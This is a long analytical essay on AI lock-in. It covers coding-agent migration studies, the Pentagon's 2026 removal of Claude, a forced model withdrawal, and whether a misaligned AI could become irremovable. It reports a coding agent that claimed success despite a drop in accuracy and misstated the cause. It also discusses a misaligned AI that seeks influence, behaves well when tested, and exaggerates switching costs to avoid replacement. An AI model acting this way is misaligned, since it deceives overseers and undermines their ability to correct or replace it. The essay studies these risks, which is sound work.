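Early evidence supports this qualified claim. *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents* (Sun, Uchôa and Assunção, 2026) tested whether an agent could reduce software's dependence on one maker's chips. The study used Anthropic's Claude Code to move ten machine-learning research projects from NVIDIA's chips to Google's. In eight cases, the results on Google's chips supported the original research finding or matched the old code's results on NVIDIA's. The agent typically worked for under two hours, and model usage cost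 $2 to $23 per project.

Checking the work was harder. Of the agent's 70 attempts, 53 failed, and 26 of those failures produced no error message. People had to step in 2.4 times per project on average. In a further test on four chips, the agent reported success even though accuracy had fallen from 86.53 to 84.89 per cent, below that of the simpler method the original research had set out to beat. When asked to explain the drop, it gave the wrong cause. The researchers had required it to compare its results with the original in the other tests, but not in this one. Few projects come with tests that would catch such a fault. Of 148 projects that Sun and colleagues collected, only seven included any tests written by their authors.

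They also cite a project in which Google used agents to move its own AI models from one programming framework to another 6.4 to 8 times as fast as people could. Suppose the £150 million switching cost in the running example is £100 million for the work and £50 million for checking it. If agents cut the cost of the work to a seventh and leave the cost of checking unchanged, the total falls to about £64 million. Spread over five years, that lowers the highest price the incumbent can charge from £130 million a year to about £113 million. This is a large gain for the buyer, but more than three-quarters of the remaining cost is checking, which agents can reduce only if the buyer can tell when to trust them.

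Having an AI do some of the work also does not make users switch models in time. An AI coding assistant is listed as a co-author of 43 per cent of the changes that Kim matched to a model's retirement, yet most users still switched only after the old model had stopped working.

AI agents may help least with the systems that locked in the Post Office and HMRC. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) lists undocumented connections and unwritten business rules among the reasons old systems are hard for agents to move. Better models will probably recover many of these rules from the code, but somebody will still have to decide which odd features of a 25-year-old system are deliberate and which are faults. For Horizon, that question went to court.

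### Dependence on the tools that write software

A company that can use AI to write its software no longer needs to rent a product like VMware's at whatever price the owner sets, but it then depends on the AI. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, argues that as AI takes over writing, testing and repairing software, control over the means of producing it becomes strategically important and creates new forms of dependence. When AI does this work, a company's specifications, test results and engineering rules also become instructions for AI agents, so its whole development process may come to rely on those agents.

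Klotz agrees that one dependence replaces another but considers the new one less binding. The company owns its code and can take it elsewhere, and several AI providers offer similar services. But the provider's system receives the company's code, requirements and business logic, which an ordinary software supplier may never see. A company can avoid sharing this information by running an open model on its own machines, though Klotz judged in May 2026 that such models were still behind the best commercial ones.

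Owning the code is less useful to a company that has nobody who understands it. A company that lays off its programmers because AI writes the code could end up as short of in-house skill as HMRC was under Aspire. Changing providers would be easier than it was for HMRC, because a rival's AI could read the code and explain it within hours, whereas Capgemini had to take on nearly all of EDS's staff. The company could therefore leave any one provider fairly easily but still be unable to do without AI.

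## Two forced withdrawals of AI models in 2026

When an AI company retires a model, it usually names a successor, and most customers switch to it. In 2026 the American government twice forced users off Anthropic's models, for different reasons. In February it ordered its agencies to stop using Claude, and in June it made the company withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The February order is the better test of how hard it is to replace an AI model, because the Defense Department had built Claude into its classified work.

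### How Claude came to be alone on classified networks

In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists an 18-month security vetting of the company among the undisputed facts. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using other firms' platforms to access versions of Claude made for national security work. That July it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years.

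OpenAI, Google and xAI received similar contracts, but in February 2026 Claude was still the only frontier model (one of the most capable available) on the classified networks. A defence official said in Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* that this was because Claude was the easiest to install on Amazon's cloud, which supplies the largest share of the Pentagon's computing. Anthropic's rivals had closer ties to other cloud companies. The Pentagon's dependence on Amazon therefore contributed to its dependence on Anthropic.

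Anthropic said that, outside the contract talks, its government customers had only praised Claude's performance. This fits step 1 of the argument about AI, in which good work leads to deeper use. By February 2026 the Pentagon did not know how much its commands relied on Anthropic, and was reportedly asking them.

### The dispute over two limits

Anthropic's terms for the department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. During talks in autumn 2025 about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

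Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also wrote that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns understandable but said that no supplier should have a veto over the military. An official told Axios that the two categories had large grey areas, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate individual uses with a company (Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026)). The Pentagon's spokesman denied that it wanted to do either of the things Anthropic had ruled out.

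Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, also worried that Claude might stop working in the middle of a mission. Anthropic could not have caused this from outside, because once a model is on the department's systems, the company cannot see what users ask it, change it or shut it down. The two limits existed only in the contract. But a model can still refuse a request because of how its developer trained it. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix this. The military used a different version and tested each new one before approving it, which should have exposed most such refusals, though probably not all.

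On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, the department would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the department was treating Anthropic as a danger to national security in the first threat and Claude as essential to it in the second. Anthropic refused the terms and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

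On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but allowed up to six months for agencies that needed time to phase them out, such as the Defense Department. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. A memo of 5 March gave the department 180 days to remove the company's products from all its systems.

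### Forecasts and the outcome

Before the order, people familiar with the dispute told Defense One that the military could go three months or longer without an equally powerful tool on its classified networks, and that replacing everything Claude did could take 12 months or more. In March, Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to begin the move, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Joe Saunders, who runs a security company that works for the government, gave the longest estimate in a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times, saying that certifying a new system in place of an existing one could take 12 to 18 months.

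In early June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026). On 10 September, six and a half months after the order, Michael said that about 90 per cent of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). In early October the department announced that it had stopped using Claude.

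The move therefore took a little over seven months, about as long as the Inland Revenue took to change its main IT supplier in 2004 and far less than HMRC later needed to leave Aspire. If the announcement is accurate, the forecasts of a year or more were too pessimistic, but the department still missed its own deadline by about five weeks. The deadline may have slipped by midsummer. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September, and TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) described this as earlier than the Pentagon's date, although 180 days from the March memo also ended that day.

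Michael's 90 per cent is hard to interpret, because it could refer to users, systems or the amount of work. If the easiest tasks moved first, the remaining tenth may have needed much more than a tenth of the effort. Michael had also negotiated with Anthropic and written the memo that justified its removal, so had reason to describe the change as a success.

### The disagreement over Maven

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, analyzes intelligence for the military and helps it choose targets. It was one of the Pentagon's most important uses of Claude. Two people familiar with the system told Reuters that many of its prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) had been written with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of them said that Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of its software.

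In March a Marine Corps colonel said the Corps would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". But the BBC's sources said Claude was still in Maven shortly before the October announcement.

Both accounts could be partly right. Maven has users in several services and commands, and some may have changed models long before others. People may also have meant different things by Claude being "in" Maven, since a workflow written with Claude Code can run without Claude once somebody has connected it to another model. However, Michael said "all", so if the BBC's sources were correct, the statement was wrong or at least too broad. The disagreement matters because Maven is the best example of a critical system built around one model. Replacing Claude there took perhaps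 four months if Maven's users changed models by early summer, and closer to seven if they did not.

### Why it took months

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models", but replacing what people had built around Claude took longer. Developers told Reuters they would lose the agents they had created to search large amounts of data. The department had to check that its replacements worked as expected. Operators also had to reconfigure the data they fed into the models and work out again how to share it with the intelligence agencies, which used Claude too.

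Security approval probably accounted for much of the delay in the first few months. Within hours of the order against Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks, but the department was still testing replacements more than three months later. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, said even installing Microsoft Office there could take "months and months and months". The department finished sooner than Saunders had predicted, so it either hurried the approvals or found that many systems did not need a full new certification.

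Civilian agencies had fewer obstacles. The General Services Administration and the Office of Personnel Management cut off access to Claude on the day of the order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it was disabling Claude before staff were instructed to work out what depended on it. These agencies could evidently manage for a while without a replacement. They had switching costs but no critical dependence. The Defense Department, by contrast, was using Claude in operations against Iran and continued to do so after the order.

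Some of the delay was deliberate. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build workflows. Others complied to protect their careers but thought the change was wasteful. One official said people had gone back to doing some tasks by hand in Excel. Kahn was more concerned about users who had learned to catch Claude's mistakes. They might keep looking for those mistakes while the new model made different ones, and so trust the new model too much in the first few months.

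It is harder to say how much the quality of the substitutes contributed. In February an official conceded to Axios that rivals were behind Anthropic in specialised government uses. An IT contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. By September, Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He and the contractor were probably comparing different versions, since the AI companies had released new models by then. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems, but mainly blamed GenAI.mil, which did not let users build agents or connect the model to their email. A better model would not have solved that problem.

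Many people also expected the dispute to end. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay the change, hoping for a settlement before the six months were up. This was reasonable. Suppose rebuilding a set of workflows costs $1 million and an official sees a 40 per cent chance that Claude will return within three months. The expected waste from starting at once is then $400,000, so waiting is worthwhile if the delay costs less than that. However, each official who waited made the department slower to leave and gave Anthropic more time to reach an agreement.

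### The court rulings

The government had acted against Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged those actions in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that most of them were illegal. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public and had denied the company a fair process. Government lawyers had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hidden. Their remaining argument was that they could not trust Anthropic not to tamper with a future version.

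The federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the designation under the second law, and upheld it on 25 September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider on 13 October. Vincent reported later that month that seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors". In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings three times since 2018.

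Neither court required the Pentagon to keep using Claude. Lin's orders expressly left it free to change suppliers, so a final victory for Anthropic would not by itself bring Claude back to the classified networks.

### From one model to several

Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, whatever the merits of its dispute with Anthropic. If the model's developer had fallen behind its rivals, soldiers would have been left with an inferior tool. The department now plans to use several models, though none from Anthropic.

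The next change should be faster if a second company's model is already approved for the same classified network, because the department can skip the step that probably delayed it most in 2026. But Michael said that each model suits different missions, so an individual command may still depend on a single model. To have a true second source, the command would need to test another model on its own work from time to time and keep its workflows ready to run on that model.

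The new suppliers may also want limits of their own, and having several suppliers helps less if they all refuse the same thing. According to Scientific American, OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's terms but soon added protections against surveillance after protests from its staff and the public.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its two most advanced models. Both became available again on 1 July. A June executive order had called for a voluntary system of government access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government had nonetheless created a licensing system in practice.

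In February the government acted mainly as a customer that wanted to leave, but in June it acted as a regulator, and customers who were satisfied with Anthropic and its models lost access. A contract clause requiring Anthropic to give notice could not have protected them against a government order. They could still switch to Anthropic's older models or to a competitor, and those who had already tested one of these alternatives were in the best position.

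Customers also had to guess how long the ban would last. Suppose a company loses $10,000 a day without its usual model, and moving to another takes five days and costs $60,000. Moving costs $110,000 in all, including the losses over those five days. Waiting costs $190,000 if the ban lasts 19 days, but only $100,000 if it lasts ten. Moving at once would therefore save the company $80,000 in the first case and lose it $10,000 in the second. Many users would probably not have moved before the ban ended, since the median delay in Kim's study of retired models was about twice as long as the ban.

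### Who had power over whom

In February Anthropic seemed to have a strong position. It supplied the only frontier model on the classified networks, users liked it, and officials expected a replacement to take months. A supplier in that position could normally ask for more money, but Anthropic asked only to keep two limits that had been in its terms from the start, which the department wanted to change. This looks more like attempted hold-up by the buyer than by the supplier, since Anthropic had spent a long time getting its clearance and had developed special models for national security users.

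Anthropic could refuse the new terms, but it could not keep its place as a supplier or interrupt the service. The department had working copies of Claude that the company could not switch off, and it could keep using them after its own deadline had passed. Its position was very different from that of VMware's customers, who needed Broadcom's continuing support, and of the F-35's owners, who could not make many repairs without the manufacturer. The department could set its own period of notice, a term in the formula for the cost of an interruption. Anthropic's main remaining leverage was over future models, because a copy that is not updated falls further behind each time a competitor releases a new model.

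Some parts of the government found those future models hard to give up. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, were starting to use Anthropic's new Mythos model, according to news reports cited in the district court's order. Anthropic had offered it for finding weaknesses in software, and senior White House officials discussed working with the company on it. A supplier that has lost a customer's trust can evidently regain some of that customer's business with a much better product.

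The government also had powers that most buyers lack. It tried to stop every military contractor from dealing with Anthropic, which told the court that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years. When Broadcom refused AT&T and Tesco the support they believed they had paid for, they could only sue. An ordinary company that depended as heavily on Claude might have needed as long to replace it, but could not have threatened the rest of Anthropic's business in the meantime.

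The Pentagon accepted months of rebuilding, lost productivity and, in some offices, a return to spreadsheets rather than agree to two limits on things it said it did not intend to do. It may have cared less about the two uses than about the precedent, since Hegseth had ordered in January that every AI contract should allow any lawful use. The episode fits step 2 of the argument about AI, in which deeper use makes replacement slower and more expensive, but it fits step 3 much less well, because Anthropic's position as a supplier did not force the Pentagon to accept its terms.

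In both cases, a government and a company disagreed about Claude, which had no part in the negotiations. The staff who delayed its removal did so because they found it useful or expected it to return, and the government wanted it removed because of the company's terms and public statements. Nobody at the Pentagon had to decide whether to remove a model that worked well but whose aims they had come to doubt.

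## Does the comparison hold for a misaligned AI?

Nobody suspected the products in the earlier cases of having aims of their own, so steps 5 and 6 of the argument about AI go beyond the historical record. Step 5 is the claim that reliance on an AI system resembles reliance on a supplier, and step 6 is the claim that a misaligned AI could therefore become impossible to remove.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a definition of loss of control in which regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible", and treats these as very different situations. "Irremovable" could mean either. Lock-in can only produce the first, because a locked-in buyer could leave but judges that it isn't worth the price.

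Suppose the operators of an AI system suspect that it is misaligned. Write *q* for the probability that they are right, *H* for the harm it would then do, and *R* for the cost of removing it, including any interruption. Write *q*′ for the probability that its replacement has an equally harmful fault. Removal is worthwhile when

(*q* − *q*′)*H* > *R*.

If *H* is £10 billion, *R* is £500 million and the replacement is certain to be sound, the operators should remove the system once they think the chance of misalignment is above 5 per cent. If deeper reliance raises *R* to £2 billion, the threshold rises to 20 per cent.

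For a catastrophe on the scale some writers on AI fear, *H* is so large that even a small suspicion would justify almost any *R*. Lock-in would then keep a system in place only if the people deciding underestimated *q* or bore little of the harm themselves. An operator that expects to bear a tenth of the £10 billion but would have to pay the whole £500 million has no financial reason to act until *q* reaches 50 per cent.

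### Power without contracts, property or courts

Broadcom could withhold support from VMware's customers, and Accenture could charge the Inland Revenue £14 million for continued use of a system, because each company owned the software involved. An AI system owns nothing and cannot sue. It could pressure its users only by refusing to work, working badly or getting people to act for it.

Refusing openly would be a poor strategy for an AI that people can still switch off. Customers already know that a company wants more money, so they learn nothing new when it demands more, but an AI that demanded to be left running would reveal that its aims differed from theirs. In the example above, that could raise *q* from 5 per cent to near certainty and make removal worthwhile at any cost below £10 billion. Working badly would also be risky, because buyers test models against each other.

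People have acted in an AI's favour without any prompting from it. Users campaigned to keep GPT-4o, and some Pentagon staff delayed the removal of Claude. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects more people to act this way in a crisis. His 2019 essay *What failure looks like* predicts that there will be "many humans who are sympathetic to AI systems".

An AI can also have influence without any legal rights. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the economists' distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. If a minister asks an AI for three ways to cut hospital waiting times and picks one, the AI has made much of the decision by choosing the three. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) studies a system that can only give advice, and compares it with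 economic models of habit and switching costs, in which a seller's actions today change later demand for its services.

The law could also change. Kulveit and colleagues mention the possibility that some AI systems will in effect own themselves. For now, an AI is much less able to bargain than a contractor. But a system can remain in place without anyone bargaining on its behalf, as Horizon did.

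### The developer's power to retrain or withdraw a model

When a contractor exploits a customer, the contractor's owners benefit. But the company that owns a misaligned model would normally want to fix or replace it. Customers' dependence on the company can make this easier, because customers who cannot easily leave will probably accept whatever model it offers next.

This safeguard is weaker if the company itself depends on the model. Christiano notes that if AI progresses very quickly, the problems in the essay could arise inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world. If a company uses a model to write its code, run its experiments and test its next model, withdrawing that model would slow the company's work while its competitors carried on.

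Some programmers are already reluctant to work without AI. In an experiment by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, 57 developers listed tasks in advance and were randomly assigned to do each one with or without AI. An increasing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. These developers had a median of ten years' experience, so most could presumably have done the work without AI, but more slowly.

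Retraining might also fail without anyone noticing. Christiano argues that if developers give more responsibility to systems that seem well behaved, seeming well behaved becomes the best way for a system to gain influence. A company would need some way to tell whether retraining had changed a model's aims or only its behaviour in tests.

### What a successor can take over

When Capgemini replaced EDS as the Inland Revenue's IT supplier, it took on EDS's staff. A new AI supplier cannot take over the old model in the same way, because what the model learned in training is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its answers, and most leading developers keep these secret.

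The loss may be smaller than it sounds, because rival developers train on much of the same public text and a new model already has most of the general knowledge. It lacks what the old model learned on the job, such as a ministry's unwritten rules and the reasons for past exceptions. The ministry has to supply these from its own staff and records. If the old model kept the records, the new one has to start from whatever the old model chose to record.

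A buyer leaving a misaligned AI could also safely keep less. It was safe to keep EDS's staff when the supplier changed in 2004, because they were not the reason for the change. A misaligned model's fault is in its weights, so the buyer has to replace the model as well as the supplier, which makes *R* larger. Sienicki and Sienicki name three things that would make *R* smaller: independent fallback systems, staff who still know the work, and tested transition procedures.

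### Harm that nobody sees

Customers can see a price rise on an invoice, but the harm from a misaligned AI might not be visible anywhere, especially if people judge the system by figures that it can influence. Christiano contrasts, for example, reducing reported crime with preventing crime. A police system that aimed to reduce reported crime could look successful while preventing less crime.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that people need to be able to tell when to override an AI, as well as be able to do it. Trust can make them worse at telling. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, cites experiments in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong. Even doctors trained to use AI followed bad advice. Sánchez warns that this evidence comes from single or limited studies. Testing a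 model before use may not be enough either. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so tests could miss dangerous capabilities.

A misaligned AI is more likely to stay in place if the harm it does is hidden, but this is not lock-in. A buyer that doesn't know of any faults keeps the product because it thinks the product is good. Horizon's faults, for example, harmed many sub-postmasters for years before the Post Office was looking for a way to replace the system.

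Lock-in begins to matter once somebody becomes suspicious, and by then the delay may have made it worse. If growing reliance adds £200 million a year to an initial removal cost of £500 million, then after five years *R* is £1.5 billion, and the level of suspicion needed to justify removal has risen from 5 to 15 per cent.

### Substitutes with the same fault

A buyer unhappy with Broadcom can move to a company with different owners and prices, but a buyer that suspects its AI is misaligned may find that rival models have the same problem, since their developers use similar methods. Suppose the probability of misalignment, *q*, is 20 per cent, the harm it would cause, *H*, is £10 billion, and the cost of removing the AI, *R*, is £1 billion. If the replacement is sound, removal prevents an expected £2 billion of harm and is worthwhile. If the replacement has a 15 per cent chance of an equally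 harmful fault, removal prevents an expected £500 million of harm, which is less than it costs, so the buyer does better to keep the existing AI.

Models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed with each other more than with the right answers. The problem was worse among larger models and among models from the same company, but using several companies' models was "not a panacea". *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It suggests overlapping training data and similar training methods and designs as possible causes.

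That correlation is weaker evidence of a shared flaw than it looks, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two forecasters picked probabilities at random and independently, with an average of 50 per cent and a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and half of the events occurred, their errors would correlate at 0.8. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that findings of this kind depend on how one expects independent models to behave, and on the choice of models and questions.

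Models could also share mistakes without sharing aims. Dung and Mai raise the more relevant question of whether the techniques for making AI safe tend to fail together. Developers increasingly combine several imperfect protections and hope that one will hold when another fails. If three protections each fail 10 per cent of the time, independently, all three fail together once in a thousand cases. If they always fail together, the second and third add nothing. Similarly, switching developers may give a buyer little extra protection if both developers rely on the same techniques.

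### Who plans the replacement

Evidence on model migration suggests that AI agents could greatly reduce the work of changing suppliers. But the agent that knows the buyer's systems best is often the one the buyer wants to replace. A buyer that uses this agent to switch is relying on the incumbent to estimate the cost of leaving, identify the dangerous steps and check whether the new system works.

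Suppose a better system is worth £100 million to a buyer and switching to it would cost £60 million. If the incumbent estimates the cost at £150 million, the buyer stays. A contractor has a financial reason to exaggerate in this way, and a misaligned AI might also have a reason to do so if its aims required it to keep running. Even without such a motive, an AI agent can wrongly report success, as the one Sun and colleagues tested did.

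One remedy is to have a rival developer's AI plan the move. The rival wants the business, so its estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, and the buyer can compare it with the incumbent's. The buyer then needs people who can judge between the two estimates, and HMRC lacked such people for much of the Aspire contract. Christiano doubts that people could keep making these judgments. Once AI systems can outthink the people who check them, other AI systems will have to do the checking, and they may have the same fault.

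### Agency rents and monopoly rents

Economists have studied a similar problem for decades. They call the person who delegates work the principal and the person who does it the agent. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar apply this framework to AI in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026). The agent knows things about itself that the principal does not (hidden information), and the principal cannot see everything the agent does (hidden action).

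An agency rent is what an agent gains because the principal cannot fully see what it knows and does. Suppose a consultant can work hard, at a personal cost worth £20,000, or take it easy. Hard work succeeds 80 per cent of the time and taking it easy 40 per cent. The client sees only whether the project succeeds and cannot fine the consultant if it fails. To make hard work worthwhile, the client has to offer a £50,000 bonus for success, because hard work raises the chance of getting it by 40 percentage points, and 0.4 × £50,000 = £20,000. The consultant then earns £40,000 on average, and the £20,000 left after subtracting the personal cost is an agency rent. The client could hire somebody else, but would have to offer the same bonus unless the new consultant was willing to pay for the job.

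A supplier earns a monopoly rent when the buyer lacks good alternatives. In the running example, the incumbent can charge £30 million a year more than its rival because switching would cost the buyer £150 million. It could do so even if the buyer saw every invoice and watched every employee. Monopoly rent therefore describes lock-in better than agency rent does, since the supplier's advantage comes from the cost of replacing it, not from secrecy. The buyer can reduce a monopoly rent by finding a second supplier, and an agency rent by monitoring more closely.

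In the AI industry, monopoly rents go to the company. The model itself might have something like an agency rent if it could use computing power or influence for its own aims while its users thought it was working for them. A misaligned AI would be most worrying if nobody could see what it was doing and no replacement was ready.

### Christiano's scenario and Hanson's objection

Christiano's essay describes a gradual loss of control in two parts. In the first, AI makes society much better at pursuing what is easy to measure, such as profit or reported satisfaction, and these measures slowly diverge from what people want.

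The second part concerns systems that seek influence. Developers train AI by keeping whatever performs well, and a system that sought influence would perform well to get it. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such systems. Training might correct them early, while they were still too crude to do well. Any that did appear would at first make themselves useful and look harmless. Some would fail badly from time to time, but people might put off expensive precautions until there was a clear warning. Eventually society would depend on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed at once. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack could then set off such a failure, and influence-seeking systems would no longer have a reason to cooperate.

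In the lock-in argument, people keep a system they suspect because removing it is too expensive. Christiano's scenario depends more on people failing to see the danger until it is too late. In both cases, the more people depend on the systems, the more they lose if the systems stop working for them.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that Christiano's fear does not fit the large literature on principals and agents. That literature has not found that cleverer agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Its models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet agency rents in them are modest. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch choosing people to run a kingdom, and argues it is far from obvious that the child would do worse with more capable ministers. He expects that as AI becomes more useful, the losses from imperfect control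 will grow roughly in proportion to the benefits, leaving people better off overall.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied in 2020 that this research provides little evidence for or against Christiano's scenario. Christiano told them that the scenario did not require unusually large agency rents. Ordinary rents could accumulate until AI systems had more influence over the future than people did, and the main harm would come from what the systems did with that influence. Economists' models measure how much an agent gains from a job, but not what it does with those gains.

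Carlier and Davidson also thought the models fitted advanced AI poorly. Economists usually assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do and that courts will enforce the contract. They seldom study agents more capable than the principal. After a long search and conversations with specialists, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. The models' results also depend heavily on their assumptions, so findings about one kind of job may not apply to another.

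One reply is that employees often surprise their employers, and economists would have had good reason to build better models if the ones that ignored such surprises had failed badly. This is a fair point about ordinary jobs, but a weaker one for agents that can do things their principals cannot understand. Hanson's monarch also has protections besides contracts, because the ministers watch one another and other people could replace them.

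Hanson says agency problems are harder when agents are "more unique" or can coordinate easily. An incumbent AI that nobody could quickly replace would meet the first condition, and many copies of one model might meet the second. The economics of agency therefore gives some reason to doubt that intelligence alone makes an agent dangerous, but less reason to dismiss a danger that comes from depending on one system.

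### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues make a broader argument that does not require any AI to seek power. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people's work. About 60 per cent of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and a state that lives on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and content. If AI did the work, both kinds of influence would weaken. People might still get richer while their share of influence shrank, or they might eventually be unable to afford land, energy and food.

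Workers' bargaining power is partly like that of a vendor with locked-in customers. Workers can bargain because an employer or a government would lose something if they stopped work. When AI can replace them cheaply, they lose that power, even though the AI has demanded nothing.

Davidson disputes much of this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes from August 2025 that Davidson calls very rough. Davidson argues that even if nobody earned wages, people would still own the companies and machines, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned. Political leaders and the heads of AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. Davidson finds the argument most convincing where AI is misaligned or where power ends up with a few people. If AI is aligned, it could be less selfish and more competent than people, so handing decisions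 to it could be very good and refusing to do so could be a serious mistake.

This objection matters for the comparison with suppliers because depending on a good supplier may be sensible. A patient depends on a surgeon and is usually better off for it. But people would have to know that an AI was aligned before they became unable to do without it, and Davidson's optimism largely assumes they could find out.

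Davidson also expects a gradual problem to leave time for a response, with help from powerful AI. Past contracts give less reason to expect a timely response. HMRC accepted in 2011 that its contract no longer met its needs, but in 2016 it still planned to use the same companies for some services until 2020.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts it as loss of control whether people passively cede control or AI systems actively undermine it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says the passive kind ends in "irreversible entanglement", when societies cannot remove AI from essential infrastructure without risking collapse and people have lost the skills to take over.

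### Evidence that people lose skills

Kim and colleagues' position paper on AI lock-in uses detailed scenarios to trace how dependence could grow, from one person's fading skills to the failure of national infrastructure during a service outage or a conflict between states. The scenarios show how this might happen, but not how likely it is. Experiments give some idea of whether skills fade.

Two studies of colonoscopy reached different results. In one, a Polish study that Sánchez reviews, doctors working without AI help found adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous, less often after AI came into routine use. Their detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study compared two periods, so something else may have changed between them.

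Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. The AI helped the less experienced doctors find more polyps of at least 5 millimetres, but neither they nor the experienced doctors did significantly worse afterwards than before. The less experienced doctors' odds of finding such a polyp afterwards were 1.03 times what they had been at the start (95 per cent confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34), and the experienced doctors' odds were 0.93 times what they had been (0.76 to 1.12). The Polish fall corresponds to odds of about 0.73 times the original, just below both intervals. A loss of that size therefore seems unlikely in the Norwegian group, though the two studies counted different things, and most of the Norwegian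 doctors used the AI for only about 100 examinations.

Results from education vary just as much. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) summarises a trial with about 1,000 high-school students. Those with an ordinary AI tutor did 48 per cent better on practice problems but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers did no detectable harm. By contrast, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that access to AI increased what students learned in one session by about a quarter, and some of the gain remained a week later. AI access also made students more likely to break the rules on the first test, which could have inflated the immediate result.

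*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 per minute without it, while those who had not asked solved 3.86. The people who asked may have been weaker at puzzles from the start. Fan concludes that the evidence does not justify claims about whole populations, because the experiments are small and the large records of AI use do not test what people can do alone.

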